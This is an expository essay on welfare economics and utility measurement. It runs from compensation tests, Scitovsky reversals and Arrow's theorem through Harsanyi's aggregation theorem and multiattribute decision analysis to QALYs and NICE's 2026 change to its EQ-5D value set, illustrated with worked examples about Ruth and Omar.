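| Situation | Ruth | Omar | Total income | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | £1,000 | £200 | £1,200 | 12.21 |
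| After, without compensation | £1,120 | £100 | £1,220 | 11.63 |
| After, if Ruth pays Omar £100 | £1,020 | £200 | £1,220 | 12.23 |

If Ruth compensates Omar, the policy makes her better off and leaves him where he was. If she doesn't, total utility falls by 0.58. On these assumptions, the policy would have to double Ruth's income, a gain of £1,000 instead of £120, to make up for halving Omar's.

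Pigou made the same criticism without the numbers. He wrote that a rise in productivity always makes an increase in welfare possible but may not produce one. He thought it misleading to say that welfare has increased merely because some set of payments would increase it. He did not expect the problem to arise often, because technical progress had so far tended to lower the price of the mass-produced goods that poor people buy. That historical claim doesn't cover other kinds of policy.

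Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, concluded that Kaldor's test is best regarded as a test of economic efficiency. On that reading, the table contains no paradox. The policy raises total income by £20 and lowers total welfare, and the test measures only the change in income. But then passing the test is not enough to recommend a policy, as Kaldor had wanted it to be.

### Two states that each beat the other

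In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky, a Hungarian-born economist, found a problem inside the test itself. It can approve a change and then approve changing back.

A small example has two goods, loaves and cheeses. In state S, Ruth has two loaves and Omar has one cheese. In state T, Ruth has one loaf and Omar has two cheeses. Ruth prefers a loaf and a cheese to two loaves, and Omar prefers the same combination to two cheeses.

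| Situation | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| S | 2 loaves | 1 cheese |
| T | 1 loaf | 2 cheeses |
| T, if Omar gives Ruth a cheese | 1 loaf and 1 cheese | 1 cheese |
| S, if Ruth gives Omar a loaf | 1 loaf | 1 loaf and 1 cheese |

Moving from S to T hurts Ruth and helps Omar. If he then gave her one of his cheeses, he would have what he had in S, and she would have a loaf and a cheese, which she prefers to her original two loaves. If they can cut up the cheese, he could give her slightly less and both would be better off than in S. The move therefore passes the test.

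Moving from T to S hurts Omar and helps Ruth. She could give him one of her loaves and still have what she had in T. He would then have a loaf and a cheese, which he prefers to two cheeses, so this move also passes the test. An economist who followed the test would therefore recommend moving from S to T, and then from T back to S.

This can't happen in the example with £120 and £100, because Omar could not compensate Ruth for going back. With only one good, or with money at fixed prices, one total is larger than the other. With two goods, T has more cheese and S has more bread, and which stock is more useful for compensation depends on who holds what. Pigou showed that a single person with settled tastes never faces the corresponding contradiction. It arises for a group because the test treats the group as if it had one set of tastes.

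### Attempts at repair

Scitovsky removed the contradiction with a double test, under which a change counts as an improvement only if it passes the compensation test and the reverse change fails it. This leaves S and T unranked. Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, showed that the double test can also be intransitive. It can rank a second state above the first and a third above the second without ranking the third above the first.

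The result can also depend on how people divide the goods. Suppose that Ruth prefers one loaf to one cheese, Omar prefers one cheese to one loaf, and neither will cut up a loaf or a cheese. The third row of the table, T*, contains the same loaf and two cheeses as T but divides them differently. T* is better than S for Ruth and no worse for Omar. No division of the goods in S would do as well for both as T*, since giving Ruth a loaf and a cheese would leave Omar with only a loaf. T* therefore passes the double test against S, though T does not.

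In 1950 the American economist Paul Samuelson concluded that one should compare everything each state makes possible. Each way of dividing a given stock of goods between Ruth and Omar yields a pair of utilities, which can be plotted as a point on a graph. The outer edge of these points is the utility frontier. On Samuelson's criterion, a new state is better only if its frontier lies wholly outside the old one, so that for any division of the old goods, some division of the new ones would be better for both people. The frontiers of S and T cross, so neither state is better by this criterion.

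Samuelson's answer is consistent, but it leaves many practical questions undecided. It also weakens Pigou's proposition about the size of the national dividend. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains that Samuelson showed a rise in national income, valued at the new prices, is not enough to determine whether the frontier has moved outwards. Even if the frontier has moved outwards everywhere, that shows only what people could have, and Omar may still be poorer than before.

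The Oxford economist Ian Little added a condition about distribution to the compensation test in *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950). He proposed that a change is desirable if it would bring about a good redistribution of wealth and the losers could not profitably bribe the gainers to oppose it. The policy that gives Ruth £120 meets the condition about bribes, because Omar would pay at most £100 to stop it and she would want at least £120. Most people would reject it under the condition about distribution. Little accepted that deciding what counts as a good redistribution requires a value judgement, of the kind Kaldor had hoped to avoid.

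Actually paying compensation would avoid most of these problems, but it would still require some judgement about distribution. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Kenneth Arrow pointed out that many different payments would leave everyone better off, and that society needs some criterion for choosing among them. For example, Ruth could give Omar either £100 or £119, and both of them would be better off.

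### Adding up money in practice

Economists usually evaluate a road or a dam by adding up each person's compensating variation, which is the amount of money a gainer would have to give up, or a loser would have to receive, after the change to be as well off as before it. If the gainers' total exceeds the losers', they count the project as a gain.

This procedure is even less consistent than the compensation test. In 1974 Robin Boadway described a change that only redistributes a fixed stock of goods and alters their relative prices. The sum of the compensating variations was positive both for the change and for undoing it. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson later found that this is the normal result when relative prices differ between two efficient states and people respond by buying different things.

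Lawyers and philosophers have used such reversals to question benefit–cost analysis as a whole, according to *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*. The objection has less force against small projects. A new footbridge hardly changes the price of bread, so an economist can treat relative prices as fixed, and the reversals do not arise. The objection is much stronger for national tariffs like the Corn Laws, which were meant to change the price of bread.

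Another defence is to judge many policies together, while accepting that each has uncompensated losers. Hicks suggested in 1941 that if a community always adopts changes that pass the test, nearly everyone will probably be better off in the end. Suppose that every policy gives £120 to one of two people and takes £100 from the other, and a coin toss decides who gains. Each person gains £10 per policy on average. After a hundred policies, a person still has about an 18% chance of being worse off than at the start. After a thousand, the chance is about 0.2%.

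The argument therefore holds only if there are a great many policies and the losses fall on different people each time. Omar has £200, so he can't afford to lose twice in a row before he gains. Under the test, losses may also fall on the same people repeatedly. Suppose a government must route flights over one of two districts with the same number of households. Households in the richer district would each pay £500 to have the planes sent elsewhere, and households in the poorer one would each accept £100 to put up with them. Under the test, the planes go over the poorer district. If the government then has to place a motorway and a waste plant, the same reasoning is likely to put both there too.

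### Whose pounds count for more

The flight path example shows what economists gained by using money. They can count noise, travel time and the price of bread in the same unit, and they base the figures on what people would pay or accept, so officials don't have to guess how annoyed people are. For a single person and small changes, the measure works about as well as Pigou claimed.

The difficulty comes when economists add the column across people, because adding pounds without weights treats a pound as equally important whoever gains or loses it. If utility is the logarithm of income, £1 gives Omar, who has £200, five times as much utility as it gives Ruth, who has £1,000. Counting their pounds equally means counting one unit of Ruth's utility as five units of Omar's. Kaldor and Hicks had hoped to avoid comparing people, but when nobody pays the compensation, recommending a policy based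 on the sum of money gives more weight to people who can pay more. Hicks's remark that equal weights are just one possible set applies to pounds as well as to pleasures. He had criticised Marshall and Pigou for adding up money values while ignoring that a pound matters more to the poor.

Distributional weights are a way of correcting this. An economist multiplies each person's gain or loss by a number that is larger for poorer people. A common formula is

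weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

where η describes how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. With η at 0, every pound counts equally. With η at 1, the logarithmic case, Omar's weight is five times Ruth's, and at 2 it is twenty-five times hers. Taking Ruth's income as the reference, the policy that gives her £120 and costs Omar £100 scores 120 − 100 = +20 when η is 0, and 120 − 500 = −380 when it is 1. (The weights are strictly correct only for small changes, and they understate the harm of losing half an income.)

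Choosing η brings back the comparison between people that Robbins placed outside economic science. Fisher's household budgets had not avoided it either. The choice hardly matters here, because the policy fails at any η above about 0.11. But if the policy had given Ruth £600, it would pass at an η of 1 and fail at 1.2, so two economists who agreed on every price and quantity could still disagree about whether to adopt it.

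## Utility derived from choices under risk and summed across people, from 1944

The distributional weights in the last example depend on how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as a person's income rises. Measuring this, even for one person, requires an interval scale, on which differences have meaning, but most everyday choices reveal only how a person ranks the options. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to build such a scale from a person's choices between gambles, without anyone having to measure or report a feeling.

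### A scale made from gambles

Suppose Ruth prefers a dry day at the beach to the cinema, and the cinema to a wet day at the beach. We assign the dry beach a utility of 1 and the wet beach a utility of 0, then offer her a choice between the cinema for certain and a gamble that gives her the dry beach with probability p and the wet beach otherwise. She will probably gamble if p is 0.99 and choose the cinema if p is 0.01. If she is indifferent when p is 0.5, the cinema has a utility of 0.5. This procedure is called the standard gamble, and each point of indifference gives the utility of one outcome.

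Suppose the same question about a museum gives 0.3. We can now calculate the utility of gambles Ruth has never considered, such as a coin toss between the cinema and the museum. She values the cinema as much as a 50% chance of the dry beach, and the museum as much as a 30% chance. Replacing each prize with its equivalent chance turns the coin toss into a 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 40% chance of the dry beach. The toss therefore has a utility of 0.4, the expected value of its prizes' utilities.

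The substitution works only if Ruth's preferences are orderly. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms, which in everyday words are:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, Ruth finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% brings the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.
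- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B for her, and some other gamble between them is worse.

She must also care only about the overall probability of each outcome, not about whether the outcome is decided in one draw or two.

Continuity rules out the strongest version of Mill's higher pleasures. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* points out that the axiom implies no good is infinitely more valuable than another. If poetry were infinitely more valuable than chocolate, any chance of poetry, however small, would be better than a bar of chocolate. Continuity requires instead that if the chance of poetry is small enough, a gamble between poetry and nothing is worse than the chocolate.

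Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies such axioms ranks gambles as if by expected utility, and that the utilities are fixed except for the choice of unit and zero. Ruth could give the wet beach 20 and the dry beach 40, but the cinema would then have to be 30, halfway between them. Utilities can also fall outside the range between the two beaches. If Ruth is indifferent between the dry beach and a gamble with a 25% chance of a week in Italy and a 75% chance of the wet beach, Italy has a utility of 4 on the scale where the wet beach is 0 and the dry beach is 1.

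This gives Ruth an interval scale and, by the same method, gives Omar another. It does not connect them.

### What rankings alone allow

In a 1950 article on social welfare and the book that followed it, Kenneth Arrow asked whether any general rule could combine people's rankings into a social ranking. In the form now usually taught, his theorem applies to at least three options and a finite group of at least two people. The rule must produce a complete and transitive ranking whatever the individual rankings are. If everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking must agree. The social ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person's preferences may always prevail. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions using only ordinal information, with no comparisons between people. Majority voting, for example, fails when Ruth ranks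 the options beach, cinema, museum, Omar ranks them cinema, museum, beach, and Lena ranks them museum, beach, cinema. Majorities then prefer the beach to the cinema, the cinema to the museum and the museum to the beach. Majority voting may produce a consistent ranking from other sets of preferences, but Arrow's conditions require a rule that works for all of them.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen traced the result to how little information Arrow's rule uses. The rule would take into account that each of two children wants the only painkiller, but not that one has a broken arm and the other a grazed knee. Sen showed that the impossibility remains even if a separate interval scale replaces each person's ranking. Comparisons between people, which Robbins had treated as value judgements, do allow acceptable rules such as utilitarian addition or maximin.

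Arrow's framework is also limited by its assumption that people are certain about the options they rank and agree on how to describe them. Mongin and Pivato (2018) find this unsurprising, because his work depended on the welfare economics of his time. The Hungarian-born economist John Harsanyi introduced risk.

### Choosing a society without knowing your place in it

Harsanyi gave his first argument in a two-page note, *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). He proposed that a judgement about society is impartial if the person making it has an equal chance of being any member of that society. That person therefore faces a gamble and, if rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, picks the society with the highest expected utility. Because the chances are equal, this is the society with the highest average utility. If every option has the same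 number of people, it also has the highest total utility.

Suppose in one society Ruth's life has a utility of 10 for the observer and Omar's has 2, while in another society both lives have 5. The averages are 6 and 5, so the observer chooses the first. Rawls later used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, to argue for maximin, which picks the second because its worst life is better. Caution alone doesn't justify Rawls's choice, because the observer's utilities already include any dislike of risk. An observer who dreaded being Omar in the first society would have given that life a utility much lower than 2.

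To produce these numbers, however, the observer has to compare being Ruth with being Omar. This means imagining each life with that person's own tastes, since Omar's cinema visits would mean little to someone who kept Ruth's love of the beach. Harsanyi thought that people make such comparisons all the time, and that better psychological knowledge would bring their judgments closer together. His argument shows how to combine the comparisons once an observer has made them, but two observers who still disagree will have no common answer.

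### Why the premises lead to a sum

Harsanyi's second argument needs no imaginary observer. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he started from the American economist Abram Bergson's proposal that social welfare could be any function of economic and other variables, chosen to fit one's values. Harsanyi showed that a few conditions leave much less freedom. In the version now usually discussed, his aggregation theorem has three premises:

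1. Each person's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
2. The overall, or moral, ranking of prospects satisfies them too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Philosophers call the third premise ex ante Pareto because it applies to prospects before anyone knows how they will turn out. These premises imply that a positively weighted sum of individual utilities represents the overall ranking.

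Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the reasoning with gifts of fruit. In a similar example, a cousin is sending Ruth and Omar a present each. Both like a hamper most and socks least. On a scale from 0 for socks to 1 for a hamper, a book has a utility of 0.6 for Ruth and a record has a utility of 0.5 for Omar. Overall utility is 0 if both get socks and 1 if both get hampers. The problem is to find the overall utility if Ruth gets a book and Omar gets a record.

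1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings the book and the record, and tails brings socks for both. In the second, heads brings Ruth the book and Omar socks, and tails brings Ruth socks and Omar the record.
2. Either way, Ruth has an even chance of the book and Omar has an even chance of the record. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall.
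3. Overall utilities obey the expected utility rule. Half the value of (book, record) must therefore equal half the value of (book, socks) plus half the value of (socks, record). Doubling everything shows that the value of both gifts together is the sum of their values apart.
4. Omar gets socks in (book, socks), so only Ruth's ranking matters there. She finds the book as good as a 60% chance of the hamper. If giving her the hamper and Omar socks has an overall value of w, then (book, socks) is worth 0.6w.
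5. Similarly, if giving Omar the hamper and Ruth socks has an overall value of v, then (socks, record) is worth 0.5v.

The overall value of the book and the record is therefore 0.6w + 0.5v. The addition comes from the arithmetic of probability in step 3, once step 2 lets us separate Ruth's gift from Omar's.

An egalitarian may also object to step 2. The first toss always treats Ruth and Omar alike, while the second always leaves one of them with socks and the other with something better. Someone who values equality for its own sake may prefer the first toss, even though the two are equally good for each person. But if they still prefer it when its chance of the good result falls from 50% to 49%, they are choosing a prospect that is worse for both Ruth and Omar.

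Ex ante Pareto is also open to objection when people hold different beliefs. Suppose Ruth is nearly sure tomorrow will be dry, Omar is nearly sure it will rain, and each has £500. Both would welcome a £100 bet, so ex ante Pareto seems to favour it. But the bet only moves £100 from one to the other, and if their utilities are logarithmic, total utility falls whoever wins. Greaves reports in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argue that people have authority over their own tastes but that their factual beliefs deserve less deference. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this case by assuming that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but people often disagree about the probabilities relevant to real policies.

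The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. If there is one hamper, and giving it to Ruth is as good as giving it to Omar, the axioms imply that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ruth. Diamond argued that the toss is better because it gives Omar a fair chance. In the title of his 1975 reply, Harsanyi asked whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". A defender of the axioms can count unfair treatment as part of the outcome, so that missing out on the hamper after a toss differs from missing out without one. But the axioms rule out less when outcomes are described this finely.

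### Who sets the weights

The gifts example leaves w and v almost undetermined. They must add up to 1 because hampers for both people are worth 1, but the premises hold whether both weights are 0.5 or w is 0.9 and v is 0.1. In the second case, the difference between socks and a hamper counts a ninth as much for Omar as for Ruth.

Harsanyi sometimes wrote as if he had derived an unweighted sum. The unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so we can always multiply Ruth's utilities by 0.9 and Omar's by 0.1, then add the results without further weights. This hides the weights in the units. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark 2012, first published in 1991) therefore describes Harsanyi's results as supporting "weighted utilitarian" rules. Greaves, who otherwise defends Harsanyi, accepts the point.

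A natural way to choose the weights is to normalise the utilities by giving everyone's numbers some feature in common. The choice of feature can decide the result. Suppose Ruth and Omar share a strip of ground between their houses, which they can use for a pond, a shed or some trees. Ruth likes the pond most and the shed least, and finds the trees as good as a 60% chance of the pond and a 40% chance of the shed. Omar likes the shed most and the trees least, and finds the pond as good as a 20% chance of the shed and an 80% chance of the trees. One method, used earlier for the beach and the cinema, gives each person's worst option 0 and best option 100. Another also gives the worst option 0, but makes each person's three numbers add up to 100.

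| Option | Ruth, best = 100 | Omar, best = 100 | Total | Ruth, sum = 100 | Omar, sum = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond | 100 | 20 | 120 | 62.5 | 16.7 | 79.2 |
| Shed | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Trees | 60 | 0 | 60 | 37.5 | 0 | 37.5 |

The first method picks the pond and the second picks the shed. Both represent Ruth's and Omar's choices between gambles perfectly, so asking them about more gambles could not show which method is right. The first has the merit of giving everyone the same distance between best and worst, and the second has the merit of giving everyone the same number of points to distribute.

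Both Ruth and Omar prefer the pond to the trees, so there is no reason to plant the trees. But without that option, each person would give 100 to one plan and 0 to the other, and both methods would produce a tie. Including an option that should never win therefore breaks the tie, in favour of the pond under one method and the shed under the other. Arrow's requirement that the ranking of two options depend only on those two was meant to exclude this. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't conflict with Arrow's, because it concerns one fixed set of individual preferences and allows different weights for a different set. Economists have derived the first method, which they call relative utilitarianism, by adding axioms to Harsanyi's, but anyone who prefers another method can reject the added axioms.

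### Preferences over gambles, or welfare

Even with the right weights, the numbers may not measure how well Ruth's life goes. In the first table of pleasures, she rated the dry beach at 10, the cinema at 1 and the wet beach at −4, which puts the cinema about 36% of the way from worst to best. The standard gamble put it at 50%, perhaps because she dislikes taking risks. If so, her choices reflect both how much she would enjoy each outcome and how she feels about gambling.

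Sen objected to Harsanyi in the 1970s that utility derived from choices under risk need not measure welfare, and Weymark later formalised the objection. Suppose each person has a definite amount of welfare and their utility for gambles is its square root. Each person's welfare and utility rank riskless outcomes in the same order, but total welfare and total utility across people can rank them differently.

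| Policy | Ruth's welfare | Omar's welfare | Total welfare | Total of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| B | 36 | 36 | 72 | 12 |

With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum favours B, while a utilitarian who adds up welfare favours A. Adding square roots amounts to giving extra weight to gains for the worse-off, which philosophers call prioritarianism. Sen held that there was "no obligation" to use the gamble-based numbers whenever one talks about welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that he came to regard the aggregation theorem as "primarily a representation theorem", a result about how to write down a ranking. They add that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept this criticism without examining it further.

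Harsanyi replied that Sen was recommending a "camouflage operation". Someone who accepts the three premises must choose policies by a weighted sum of gamble-based utilities, and refusing to call those utilities welfare changes the description but not the choices. This is a good answer to someone who accepts the premises and disputes only the name, but it gives no reason to think that the sum is the one Bentham or Sidgwick had in mind. In a dialogue Sen wrote about the dispute, the characters disagree about this point. One asks how to relate the other's welfare numbers to observed behaviour, and the other answers that they come from introspection.

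Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" had a precise quantitative meaning before the 1940s. Whether a cubic package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide depends on whether "big" refers to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. Ordinary use settles which package is bigger but not what counts as twice as big. On her view, "well-being" was similarly unsettled, so Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise and then show that utilitarianism holds in that sense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had made a related comparison with temperatures, which could only be ranked until scientists developed thermometry. Greaves adds that if "well-being" already had a definite meaning that did not match gamble-based utility, Harsanyi's premises would show that even weighted utilitarianism is false.

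Her argument is more convincing for well-being in general than for pleasure. Bentham and Edgeworth both counted duration, which already has a scale. Suppose Ruth can choose between a certain hour of steadily pleasant swimming and a coin toss for three such hours or none, which offers an average of 1.5 hours. If she takes the certain hour, her utility for three hours is less than twice her utility for one, although on Bentham's account three hours at the same intensity contain three times the pleasure. A hedonist can call her cautious, or even unwise, without concluding that the third hour was less pleasant. For hedonistic act utilitarianism, Sen's objection is therefore more than a dispute about terminology.

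Other attempts to connect the two quantities remain disputed. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark accepted that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think their proposal met the objection. Dietrich's *Welfare vs. Utility* (2022, revised 2026) argues that natural assumptions lead to a different measure of welfare, still based only on evidence about order. Using this measure changes the result of Harsanyi's theorem. Sen's side could treat it as the independent scale that Harsanyi doubted existed, but Greaves could treat it as another possible meaning of "well-being".

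### What the theorem justifies

Bentham told legislators to add up people's balances but gave no argument for adding them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that Mill and Sidgwick also took the sum for granted, and they consider Harsanyi's work a strong candidate for the most important contribution to ethical theory in the twentieth century. The praise is fair as far as addition is concerned, because anyone who wants to multiply utilities, or look only at the worst-off, now has to say which of three fairly modest premises is false. Those who reject ex ante Pareto or the axioms for overall value have reasons for doing so, and Harsanyi's theorem hasn't ended the argument.

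The theorem gives much less support to a particular calculation. It justifies adding utilities inferred from gambles, so someone who adds up ratings of pleasure needs a separate argument that the ratings match those utilities. It also doesn't provide an exchange rate between Ruth's utility and Omar's, so they could answer any number of questions about gambles, agree on every probability, accept all of Harsanyi's premises and still not know whether to dig a pond or build a shed.

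## Eliciting utilities in decision analysis and health care, from the 1960s

People could use utilities derived from gambles to make practical decisions without settling what the numbers measured. In the 1960s Howard Raiffa of Harvard University and others built a consulting method, decision analysis, around these utilities. Their clients often had conflicting aims, such as a cheap airport and a quiet one, and needed a single number for outcomes that differed in several respects. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, considered measuring the client's preferences the weakest part of the method. Analysts might put years of work into modelling the effects of each option, then give their report to someone who weighed the results in their head within a week.

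### From objectives to one number

Keeney and Raiffa set out a remedy in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Suppose Ruth has two job offers, one paying £33,000 a year with 32 days of holiday, the other £41,000 with 24 days. An analyst would take her through these steps:

1. Structure the objectives. Ruth wants money to spend and time off.
2. Choose an attribute, or measurable scale, for each objective, with a range that covers the options. She chooses pay from £25,000 to £45,000 and holiday from 20 to 40 days.
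3. Test for independence. The analyst asks about gambles on pay with holiday fixed at 20 days, then asks again with it fixed at 40. If Ruth's answers stay the same, pay is "utility independent" of holiday. The analyst then tests holiday in the same way.
4. Draw a curve for each attribute. Ruth finds £33,000 as good as a 60% chance of £45,000 and a 40% chance of £25,000, so its utility, u₁, is 0.6. By the same method, 32 days of holiday have a utility, u₂, of 0.8.
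5. Find the scaling constants. Ruth finds a job with the best pay and the least holiday as good as a 50% chance of the best on both attributes and a 50% chance of the worst on both, so k₁ is 0.5. For the worst pay with the most holiday, the matching chance is 30%, so k₂ is 0.3.
6. Combine the numbers.
7. Check them against further questions, and vary them to see whether the choice changes.

With three or more attributes, the analyst also checks that the trade-off between two of them does not depend on the rest. For example, the pay Ruth would give up for an extra week of holiday should not depend on the length of her commute.

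If Ruth passes these tests, only two formulas are possible in step 6. When the scaling constants add up to 1, the utilities simply add:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

Otherwise the formula is multiplicative:

1 + K·u = (1 + K·k₁·u₁) × (1 + K·k₂·u₂) × … × (1 + K·kₙ·uₙ)

The constant K ensures that the best possible outcome has a utility of 1. For Ruth this means that 1 + K = (1 + 0.5K) × (1 + 0.3K), and the nonzero solution is K = 1.33. The utility u of the job with more holiday satisfies 1 + 1.33u = 1.40 × 1.32, so u is about 0.64. If the better-paid job has u₁ = 0.9 and u₂ = 0.35, its utility is about 0.62, so Ruth should take the job with more holiday.

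The lead is small. If she had answered 55% instead of 50% to the first question in step 5, the better-paid job would have ranked first.

K is positive here because the scaling constants add up to only 0.8. The best pay alone takes Ruth halfway from the worst job to the best, and the most holiday alone takes her 30% of the way. The remaining 0.2 comes from having both, perhaps because she would spend the money on travel. Pay and holiday are therefore complements, so improving one matters more when the other is good. Ruth would also prefer a coin toss between the best job and the worst (expected utility 0.5) to one between high pay with little holiday and low pay with a lot (0.4). If the constants add up to more than 1, K is negative and the attributes are substitutes, so improving one matters less when the other is good.

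The procedure can put very different things on one scale. Keeney assessed a utility function with eleven attributes, including deaths, radioactive waste and electricity generated (*Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs*, 1975). This deals with the commensuration problem for whoever answers the questions, but it doesn't show that anyone else should accept the same exchange rate between deaths and electricity.

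### The Mexico City airport

In 1971 Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to advise the President on how to develop Mexico City's airports for the rest of the century. According to the public management scholar Borins, the Ministry wanted to close the existing airport, which the city had surrounded, and build a new one at Zumpango, 40 kilometres to the north.

Richard de Neufville, Keeney and Raiffa analysed the options with the Ministry. Keeney and Raiffa, in their chapter *Airport Development for Mexico City*, put the consultants' share of the work at 50 man-days. Keeney (1973), in *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives*, described six attributes, and the analysts elicited a utility function over them from the Director of Airports. The published scaling constants were as follows:

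| Attribute | Measure | Scaling constant |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Aircraft operations per hour | 0.60 |
| Cost | Millions of pesos | 0.48 |
| Safety | People killed or seriously injured per accident | 0.35 |
| Social disruption | People displaced | 0.18 |
| Noise | People exposed to high noise levels | 0.18 |
| Access | Travel time to the airport | 0.10 |

The constants add up to 1.89, which makes K about −0.88, so the Director treated the attributes as substitutes. The low figure for access means that going from the longest journey the study considered to the shortest was worth little to him compared with, say, going from the lowest capacity to the highest. It does not show that he thought travel time unimportant in general.

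This first model compared ways of dividing domestic, international and military flights between the sites. A second model dealt with what the government should do next, and added political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change course. The advice was to upgrade the existing airport before committing irrevocably to Zumpango. Keeney reported that the work had a major effect on the Ministry's recommendations, but he was unsure how much it influenced the final decision.

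The government expropriated land at Zumpango in 1974. Local opposition prevented construction, and the government revoked the expropriation in 2001. Borins points out that the old airport meanwhile grew to handle nearly 40 million passengers a year. A later administration started a replacement at Texcoco, closer to the city. The next administration cancelled that project after a public consultation in 2018 and opened a civil airport at a military base in the municipality of Zumpango in 2022.

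Borins considers the original advice prescient, and keeping the options open looks wise in hindsight. This is only limited evidence for the utility function, since an analyst might have given the same advice without one. Two of the six attributes measured harm to people living near the airports, but the Director decided how much that harm counted against cost and capacity. The families who would have lost their homes had no part in setting the 0.18 for displacement, and local opposition eventually kept the site empty.

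Some analysts consulted more widely. Keeney describes a study of nuclear power stations in New England in which Jacques Gros assessed separate utility functions for environmentalists, power companies, regulators and local groups by questioning people who knew each group's interests. A study of treatments for cleft lip and palate surveyed 89 clinicians and 30 parents, and found so little difference between them that one representative function could serve for all. When groups differ, the analyst has to combine their utility functions into one, using weights that Harsanyi's theorem does not specify.

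### Quality-adjusted life years

Health services have to compare a drug that relieves pain with one that prolongs life. Their usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which equals one year in full health. A year in worse health counts as a fraction, so four years at a value of 0.75 make three QALYs. Being dead has a value of zero, and states that people consider worse than that get negative values.

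One way to find the values is the standard gamble, in which the two possible results are full health and immediate death. If a person finds a state of health as good as an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death, the state has a value of 0.8. The time trade-off, which George Torrance and colleagues introduced in Canada in 1972, avoids probabilities. The person compares ten years in the state with a shorter time in full health, and if eight healthy years are just as good, the value is again 0.8. This assumes that every year is worth the same. Someone who cares mainly about seeing their children grow up may be willing to give up the last few years even if they don't find the state that bad, so the method gives it too low a value.

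Asking every patient such questions would take too long, so researchers ask a sample of the public to value some states of health and use a statistical model to estimate the rest. The resulting value set converts each patient's answers on a standard questionnaire into a single number. In Britain the questionnaire is usually the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression.

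The older version of the EQ-5D has three levels for each question, so it describes 243 health states. The British value set for it came from time trade-off interviews with about 3,000 people in 1993. Paul Dolan's model starts at 1 and subtracts 0.081 for any departure from full health, a further 0.069 for some problems with walking and 0.123 for moderate pain. The health state of a patient with both problems therefore has a value of 0.727. A drug that removes the pain for ten years but doesn't affect walking produces 1.23 QALYs. At an extra cost of £27,000, that is about £22,000 per QALY.

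The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on what to fund, compares such figures with a threshold. In 2026 NICE raised the threshold to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY, so the drug would probably pass.

NICE also changed the values themselves. A newer version of the EQ-5D has five levels for each question and describes 3,125 health states, but Britain long lacked an accepted value set for it. Assessors therefore converted patients' answers back to the older scale, a workaround that ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) describes as methodologically inferior. A new value set uses the preferences of 1,200 people (NICE, 2025). NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the set, as Lamb (2026) reported in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, written for the pharmaceutical industry's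 trade association.

The new set rates almost every health state higher, with the largest increases for severe states. Suppose a severe state rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and a mild one from 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping a patient alive for a year in the severe state now produces 0.5 QALYs instead of 0.3, while a year of improvement from severe to mild produces 0.4 instead of 0.5. Biz, Hernandez Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, found this pattern in past appraisals. Cancer treatments that extend life produced 12.5% more QALYs on average under the new set, while non-cancer treatments that improve life without extending it produced 37.5% fewer.

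For treatments that do not affect length of life, NICE put the average rise in cost per QALY at 59%. A rise of that size would take a drug from £20,000 per QALY to about £32,000, above the lower end of the new threshold, even though the drug works as well as before. NICE accepted that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, but argued that the new values are more accurate. They may well be, but NICE also lists changes in the population, in public awareness of health and in how people are asked as reasons for replacing the old set, so the two sets alone can't show how much of the difference reflects a change in what people want.

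A value set also averages across people. If Ruth would give up five years out of ten to be free of a certain pain and Omar would give up one, their values for living with the pain are 0.5 and 0.9, and the average is 0.7. Averaging treats the difference between being dead and being in full health as the same for both of them, which is a convention, like the earlier rescaling from 0 to 1. Health economists can defend it as a fair public rule because it counts a healthy year the same for a poor patient as for a rich one, unlike a measure based on what people would pay.

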